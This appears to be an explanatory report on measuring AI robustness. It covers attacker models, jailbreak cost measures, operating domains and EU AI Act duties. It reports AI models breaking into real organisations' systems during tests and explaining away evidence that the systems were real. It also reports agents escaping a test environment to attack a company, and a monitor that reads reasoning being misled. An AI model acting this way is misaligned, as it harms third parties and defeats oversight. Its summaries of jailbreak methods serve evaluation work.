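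The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small changes are a useful test problem even if no attacker is limited to them. They acknowledge that Goodfellow and others originally intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on it can be valuable basic research if it teaches us something about how networks fail. The toy problem can also expose a weakness that a less restricted attacker could exploit. A pirate who can crop and recolour a video can also change each pixel slightly, so a detector that fails against small changes made by an attacker who knows only what the pirate knows will fail against the pirate too.

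Passing the toy test is much weaker evidence. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules, by allowing any change to the background that left the digit readable. The network's accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that the best solutions to the toy problem worked by optimising the score directly and did not seem to carry over.

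More recent evidence also suggests real attackers often make obvious changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing website detector. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple edits such as cropping and blurring instead of optimisation. The sample could not include pages that fooled the detector completely, so the study might have missed more sophisticated attacks.

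### Comparison and protection

Testing a defence against attackers who have studied it conflicts with decision theorists' idea of a fair comparison. Decision theorists can excuse a theory for losing on an "evil" problem built around it, but a security engineer can't dismiss a loss to such an attacker so easily.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of an AI agent that buys office supplies. A dishonest seller runs a copy, finds a pair of offers from which the agent reliably picks the worse one, and puts both on sale. The prices are the same for every customer, so the problem is extensional, and almost any other agent would do better. This is an unfair way to compare buying agents, because the seller could have searched for offers that trick a rival instead. But the agent's owner still loses money, and should count the problem when deciding whether the agent is safe to use. The problem also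 counts under the rule adapted from cryptography, because a correct agent would pick the better offer.

A tailored problem matters for protection only if a real attacker could build it and would have a reason to. The seller needs a copy of the agent, a way to make it offers and a profit motive. By contrast, Fallenstein's evil problems for theories that consult every possible proof need a program that no real computer could run, so a security engineer can ignore them.

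Some attackers respond to an agent's algorithm rather than to anything the agent does. A saboteur might disrupt every agent made by one company, however those agents behave. Decision theorists exclude such cases from the fair problem class because no choice by the agent would have helped. The agent's owner still has to plan for the saboteur but should not expect a better decision procedure to reduce the risk. An evaluator should not mark down the agent's decisions because of the sabotage.

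The chosen-ciphertext game is both fair and tailored. The same rules apply to every scheme, but the definition covers every efficient attacker, including those designed to break a particular scheme, so two schemes can face different opponents in a fair comparison. This works because the key is secret. To build an evil problem, the designer has to work out what the target will do, and an attacker who knows an encryption algorithm still cannot run it with the owner's key. By contrast, anyone with a copy of an AI system's weights can run the system as often as they like. If the system has no hidden randomness, they can also know exactly how it will respond, so the developer has to make it correct throughout the problem class or restrict who can submit inputs.

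NIST's taxonomy runs into the same conflict, though it does not use the decision theorists' notion of fairness. In it, Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods, and they call for standard benchmarks. They also want researchers to test each new defence against unforeseen attacks. A fixed set of attacks makes scores comparable, but developers can prepare for it. If testers design new attacks for each defence, the scores depend partly on the testers' skill. Benchmark designers could follow the cryptographers and fix the attacker's goal, access and permitted changes, but let attackers use whatever method works best against each defence.

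## Measuring robustness by the attacker's cost

Even when a test specifies the attacker's goal and access, the attacker's effort can vary. Most AI systems fail against someone who tries for long enough, so testing only whether they can be broken gives nearly all of them the same result. Security engineers therefore also estimate a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it. Researchers now do this for language models, where an attack that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

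### Success as a function of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63.2% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. Automated attacks can realistically make this many attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a program that sent a chatbot thousands of prompts until it answered a dangerous question.

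Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker's prompts tend to resemble one another. Suppose one technique in a thousand always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks a technique at random and tries 5,000 rewordings of it still has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success on later attempts, though a provider may lower it by suspending the account or fixing the flaw.

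The ranking of two systems can depend on the number of attempts, *n*. If each system had its own fixed *p* and attempts were independent, the system with the lower *p* would be ahead at every *n*. But system A might have a 1% chance of complying at each attempt, whatever the request, while system B always answers 5% of harmful requests and never answers the others.

| Attempts per request | Harmful requests A answers | Harmful requests B answers |
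|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5% |

B looks five times worse in a test with one attempt, and A looks almost 13 times worse in a test with 100.

### Counting the attacker's compute

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine asking two models to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but a test that allows ten queries scores both as 100% unsafe. Counting queries can also be misleading, because one attack may run the target model once per query while another runs it more than a hundred times.

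They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. When a model with *N* parameters processes *L* tokens (words or pieces of words), they estimate

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L.

They add up the compute used by the target, by any model that helps the attacker, and by a judge model that decides whether each answer is harmful. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average compute used so far, and note where the curve first reaches 50%.

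They tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and allowed each attack up to ten queries per request. The main benchmark had 200 harmful requests, and they ran each test ten times. The attacks used ready-made templates, rewriting by a second language model, or optimisation based on the target's internals. The table shows each attack's success rate within ten queries and, in brackets, the compute needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of FLOPs. The first four rows are successive training stages of one model, Tulu 3.

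| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any safety training | 100% (9.2) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (59.3) |
| After training on example answers | 50% (52.4) | 42% (never) | 31% (never) |
| After training on preferences | 67% (40.9) | 75% (79.9) | 52% (521.2) |
| After training on checkable tasks | 90% (25.7) | 79% (72.4) | 54% (503.6) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% (8.2) | 99% (15.5) | 99% (20.0) |
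| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% (22.8) | 97% (38.9) | 73% (399.7) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 86% (21.2) | 98% (31.3) | 36% (never) |
| The same, with extra safety training | 83% (24.5) | 75% (44.8) | 67% (189.0) |

In the first row, all three attacks always succeed within ten queries, but optimisation needs more than six times as much compute as templates to reach a 50% success rate. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after it had learned from example answers. The two later training stages made it easier to attack, so the final version of a model is not necessarily the most robust.

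Larger models took more compute to attack, mainly by optimisation. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed for 50% rose twentyfold for optimisation but less than threefold for templates. Much of the twentyfold rise comes from running a bigger model. By the formula, each step against a model 15 times the size takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to fool. Attackers have to supply that extra compute only if they run the model themselves.

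Extra safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to rewriting but much less resistant to optimisation. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on natural-language prompts, which did not prepare the model for the strange strings that optimisation finds. Against rewriting, the original was more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained version at larger ones, so a test at a single budget could rank either first. The compute needed also depended on the topic. Template attacks on the safety-trained version took about five times as much compute to reach 50% for harassment as for cybercrime.

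They also tried attacks from one model on another, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The success rate levelled off at 15%, so more compute on the first model would probably have gained little. (The paper names two different source models in different places.)

Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend judging models by these curves instead of by attack success at a fixed number of queries. They say developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not to achieve perfect robustness. Their tests did not include attacks designed around a particular defence, which would probably have cost less.

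The absolute figures are also doubtful. By the paper's formulas, one optimisation step against an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 200 trillion FLOPs, yet the table gives 59.3 trillion as the total for reaching 50% on the first model. The figures are therefore better for rough comparisons than as estimates of the compute an attack would need.

### Other budgets

Each way of measuring effort suits a different comparison.

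| Budget | What it makes comparable | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Attacks on a service that limits or bans users | The work done between queries |
| Compute | Different kinds of automated attack, on any hardware | Human skill and the provider's prices |
| Money | The cost of an attack and its value to the attacker | Tools and skills the attacker already has |
| Expert hours | Safeguards that take ingenuity to defeat | Differences between experts, and computer time |
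| Naturalness | Attacks that must get past a filter or a human reader | Whether anyone is checking |

The software toolkit *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample answers to it. One attacker may put a lot of effort into finding a prompt that works almost every time, while another finds a prompt with little effort and sends it repeatedly until it works. This difference matters if the provider limits queries, and a single total would hide it.

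Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the dollar cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak for four leading models in July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

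Those averages divide total spending by the number of successes, so near-copies of one jailbreak make a model look cheaper to break. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak, with a discount for near-copies. If the attacker screens each jailbreak on eight requests before testing it fully, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These figures exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The ranking stays the same without the screening, but the cost is about five to eleven times as high.

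The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. An experienced tester put together 500 jailbreaks by hand, of which 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% of the random ones. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has the team's software.

For the two models that withstood the test, Timm and colleagues estimate that any universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 to find. They reason that if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because 0.997^1000 is about 5%. The bound covers only attackers who draw on the same pool of techniques. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, but a real attacker could use them.

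### How natural a prompt must look

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit attackers to prompts that resemble ordinary text. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text, and used the counts to estimate the probability of every pair. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, and their perplexity is

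( 1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇ )^(1/7),

where each *P* is the probability of a token given the one before it. Unusual pairs raise the perplexity. A prompt breaks the rule if any eight consecutive tokens exceed a limit, which Boreiko and colleagues set so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also record the attacker's FLOPs.

The study tested five attacks on ten open models. The rule almost completely stopped the two optimisation attacks in their original form. But after these attacks were adapted to the rule, the strongest succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without it. The three attacks designed to produce natural-sounding prompts averaged only 10% to 19%.

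A stricter limit protects better but rejects more ordinary text. With the limit set to let 95% of ordinary text through, the strongest attack rarely exceeded a 25% success rate on one model. The filter's rejection rate also depends on the language. It rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish, because the text used for its counts was mostly English. A provider using this filter would probably block many innocent questions in Finnish.

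### Hours of expert work

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) provides the main official figures. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long. Part of the difference is that the expert could use a publicly known flaw against the first system but had to develop a new attack against the second. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

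AISI found that this improvement was much smaller for some developers, for misuse outside biology, and for models whose weights anyone can download. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for breaking different companies' latest models. More recently, in May 2026, The Star reported that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

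Developers publish their own figures. SC Media reports that participants in a public bounty for Claude Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only for particular, simpler tasks. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate for universal jailbreaks below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But many participants probably tried similar ideas, so the evidence is weaker than that.

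AISI can test safeguards before release only if the developer gives it access. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI this access for its newest model. AISI could still test the model later, but the public would already be using it.

### Which breaches count

These figures are hard to compare because the testers define success differently. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of harmful requests and the answers are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues require success on 75% of requests in one field but do not check accuracy. Their automated judges missed about 24% of the successes that people identified, so their count may be too low.

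The definition can have large consequences. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, three days after their release. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

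Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the breach was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and the researchers had got only into the filters' margin of safety. Fable 5's filters create this margin by deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes breaches of the margin from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another claim, made shortly after the launch, that Anthropic also rejected.

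Anthropic has since proposed a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its severity is 0 regardless of the other scores. In one example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, when it became public in December 2021 would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

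This is a sensible way to decide which breaches to fix first, but a poor measure of how well safeguards work. A breach becomes less severe on this scale whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the original safeguard failed in the same way. Evaluators should therefore report the cost of getting past the safeguard separately from what the attacker gains.

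### Objections to cost measures

One objection is that costs fall as attack tools improve. A measured cost is what one team spent with the tools it had, and a better attacker may need less. *AdversariaLLM* reports that fixing errors in how existing software handled text raised one attack's success rate by up to 28%, with the same model and algorithm.

Researchers disagree about whether making an attack require more compute counts as robustness. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own predictions to judge whether text looks natural. The best attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much compute against the second. They say the extra compute gives a false sense of security because the model is just as vulnerable, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues would count it as protection. It does protect against an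 attacker who lacks the compute for the search, but only until someone finds a more efficient one. Published estimates of the compute an attack needs should therefore include the date and describe the tools used, and evaluators should repeat the measurement as tools improve.

Attacks can also become harder. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Developers can't make this kind of repair to models that people have already downloaded.

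Another objection is that one person can develop an attack and share it with everyone. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and a thousand people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. Evaluators should therefore measure the effort needed to reuse a known attack as well as to discover a new one, and how long the developer takes to block an attack once it is public. The gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours in AISI's figures partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and discovering one.

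A budget that is realistic for a hobbyist is far too small for a state. A cost of $14,200 would deter most curious teenagers but no intelligence agency, and a criminal group could easily pay an expert for seven hours. An evaluator who reports results at several budgets should say which kind of attacker each represents. However, no affordable test can match the effort of the largest attackers, so a system that survives every budget tested may still fail against them.

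Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. If several models can give the same dangerous help, the attacker only has to pay to break the one that is cheapest to break. By the paper's estimate, defeating Grok's chemical-weapons safeguards costs about $102, so the much stronger safeguards on Claude and GPT do little to stop a determined attacker from getting help that Grok can also give.

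## Declared operating conditions and foreseeable misuse

Developers can't test a system against every attacker or in every situation. Engineers who build cars and aircraft therefore declare an operating domain, the conditions under which they designed the system to work. The developer has to argue that the system is safe inside the domain and make sure it takes a safe action when it leaves. Lawmakers use a broader scope that also includes misuse the developer could have foreseen.

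### A car on a motorway

SAE International, which sets standards for vehicle engineers, calls a driving system's declared operating conditions its "operational design domain". SAE's document J3016 (2021) defines this as the conditions in which the system is "specifically designed to function", including any limits on place, weather, time of day, roads and traffic. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) supplies a vocabulary for describing the domain. It covers scenery, such as road type; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the car's speed.

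A developer might declare that its system drives only on motorways with a central barrier, at up to 95 km/h, and never in snow or fog. The car has to recognise when it is about to leave these conditions. At Level 3 on SAE's scale of automation, it asks the person in the driving seat to take over. At Level 4 it has to reach a safe state by itself, such as by pulling over and stopping. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its declared conditions. The argument has to cover what happens when the car leaves those conditions, and an independent assessor has to check it.

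Even inside the domain, some collisions are unavoidable because another car can cut in too close for any driver to stop in time. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, therefore forbids only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance models a careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to notice the other car, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the brakes reached full force at once, a driver closing on the other car at 40 km/h would need about 21 metres. At that closing speed, a system fails if it hits a car that cut in 30 metres ahead, but may not fail if the car cut in 10 metres ahead. This standard makes the test possible to pass, but it may excuse collisions that a good machine would avoid, because a machine can react faster than a person.

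### A camera that finds the runway

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the domain of a whole system from the domain of the machine-learning component inside it. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a camera system that finds the runway as a plane comes in to land. The domain of such a system might specify the airports, the angle of approach and the weather. The domain of its neural network also has to describe properties of the pictures it receives, such as brightness and blur, because a dirty lens can give the network pictures unlike any in its training data even when the plane is flying in permitted weather.

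EASA wants developers to state the range of each parameter and how its values are distributed. It calls a situation an edge case if one parameter has a rare value, and a corner case if several do at once. Suppose 1% of approaches face a low sun and, independently, 1% have snow beside the runway. Among 20,000 random approaches, about 200 will have a low sun and about 200 will have snow, but only about two will have both. A developer who checks each parameter separately will conclude that the data cover the domain well, despite having almost no data on snow in low sun. Testers have to look for such combinations deliberately.

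### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act also starts from the developer's declaration, but goes beyond it. *Article 3*, the definitions page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in the instructions, the technical documentation, and any sales material, so a company cannot exclude a use in the manual while advertising it elsewhere.

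Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Suppose a company sells a program that suggests the order in which recruiters should read job applications. Busy recruiters will predictably read the first ten and reject the rest. The company has to consider this misuse even though it did not intend it. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) adds that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional".

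Article 9 turns the definitions into duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In the text published by the European Commission, providers have to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use;
- estimate the risks of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that emerge from data collected after the sale;
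- adopt measures against the risks.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, so its standard, like the driving regulation's, depends on what was foreseeable and preventable. It also requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider set beforehand, which makes it harder to change the thresholds after seeing the results.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, separates accidents from attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. They must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to change their behaviour, for example by poisoning the training data or submitting adversarial examples. A job applicant who hides instructions to a screening program in a CV is such a third party. A recruiter who prompts the program to ignore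 its rules is an authorised user, so that case fits more naturally under foreseeable misuse.

Neither article specifies how much effort an attacker may make or how much misuse a company should foresee. Teichmann, in a study of what the Act counts as reasonable, reads it as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art. If so, the problem class grows as knowledge spreads, because a previously unpredictable way around a safeguard becomes foreseeable once someone publishes it.

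### Dates and standards

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that generate sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts |
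| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, so Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to them directly. A high-risk system that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the part on robustness.

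Little of the technical detail was ready in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary by Luxembourg's standards portal. The standard for quality management had been published, but those for risk management and cybersecurity were still drafts, and none of the main European drafts listed had "robustness" in its title. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date the quality-management standard enters into force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow a published standard are presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

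To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard. The draft on risk management also requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels. Two companies could therefore follow the finished standard correctly and still accept very different levels of risk in similar systems.

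### When the domain is nearly everything

A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no natural limit on its operating conditions comparable to restricting an automated car to motorways. SAE had a similar problem in J3016 when defining Level 5, the highest level of driving automation, which allows no restrictions on where or when the car can drive. A Level 5 car may still stop for a flood or a white-out, because it has to handle only conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. No single human skill can set the limit in the same way for a system that writes software, translates contracts and discusses medical symptoms.

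The AI Act describes a general-purpose system as one that can "serve a variety of purposes", and moves some of the responsibility to whoever chooses a purpose. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on a provider's duties. The chatbot's developer normally has to share documentation and known failures, and give the employer access for testing. Under the July amendments, however, the developer doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the employer responsible for testing a system it knows much less about than the developer does.

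Lawmakers can specify a harm instead of listing every use. The ban that took effect this month covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator falls under it if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards and correct reported misuse. They do not have to prevent output that requires "significant technical modification". The ban is much closer to a usable specification than Article 15 because it defines the failure and partly describes the attacker.

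### How developers choose what to test

The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers also start from harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff look for the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then set the lowest level of capability that would make a model dangerous. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, asked staff to map the most likely and most consequential combinations of attacker, method and harm.

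All three methods concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, mainly biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. This is a sensible use of expensive testing, but the frameworks don't try to measure ordinary reliability, so a model can pass and still give bad medical advice. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable also favours dangers for which tests already exist. The 2025 version of its framework put "undermining safeguards" in a separate group for further research, not among the risks it tracked. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models limits developers' freedom to choose which risks to test. It names four that developers of the most capable models must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The developers still write most of the detailed scenarios.

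### Conditions that did not hold

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

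Whether such a failure counts against the model is disputable, because the testers had broken their own conditions. Anthropic's position changed over the summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, while the September assessment also found the models at fault. The later view is better supported. One of the models stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, so the situation was not one in which every system had to fail. (Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck, since the model usually carried on.)

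Anthropic has added its first pre-release test that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no solution within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the test really is a simulation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that it was. Their lower rate is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if the declared conditions were false again.

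California's suit against OpenAI depends on what a developer should have foreseen. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state claims that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators full details.

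No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI would have a stronger defence in the timing of the 80 incidents. Foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known before the attack, so only incidents that preceded it can support the state's claim.

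### Narrowing the domain until the system passes

If developers choose the operating domain, they can raise a system's score without improving the system. Suppose a pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most 0.5% of pedestrians and performs as follows.

| Conditions | Share of all pedestrians it meets | Share of these it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 60% | 0.1% |
| Rain by day | 25% | 1% |
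| Fog | 10% | 5% |
| Rain at night | 5% | 10% |

The detector misses 1.31% overall and fails. If the developer excludes fog and rain at night, the same detector misses 0.36% and passes.

Whether this is a trick depends on how often the car hands over control when it leaves the domain. If it does so in 90% of the excluded cases, the detector misses 0.47% of the pedestrians it meets while in use, which is still within the limit. If the car recognises only half of those cases, the figure rises to 0.88%. An evaluator should therefore test the system together with whatever detects the exit, and report the share of real use that the domain covers, which is 85% here. A rival system that passes with a domain covering 40% has met the same standard on a much easier task.

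A driver or a sensor also has to be able to recognise the boundary in advance, as with visibility below 100 metres. Otherwise, a developer could declare that the system works on "suitable roads" and, after any crash, call the road where it happened unsuitable. That would be like removing every question the system got wrong from a benchmark.

An independent reviewer, if there is one, can object to a boundary like that. Under the AI Act, though, providers of most of the listed high-risk uses assess their own compliance, so the same company declares the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and decides whether its system has passed. The July amendments give the Commission's AI Office power to inspect some providers and appoint outside experts, but this generally happens after the system is on sale. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its incidents, with access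 to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. Voluntary reviews like this are valuable, but a company that expected an unfavourable result could decline one.

Monitoring can show that a system has left its domain, but only if someone checks the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor meant to detect when a system leaves its domain therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the system's own description of its environment.

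Reports of failures can enlarge the problem class. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard on hazards that arise in cars even when nothing has broken, divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are supposed to find unknown hazards and add them to the known ones, which they can test for. Article 9's requirement to use data collected after the sale serves the same purpose.

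The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, which limits how much regulators will learn this way. If a hospital uses a scan reader with a scanner that the maker never approved, and by luck no patient is harmed, the event does not qualify. A maker that also records such near misses can learn, before anyone is hurt, that customers are using its system outside the domain.
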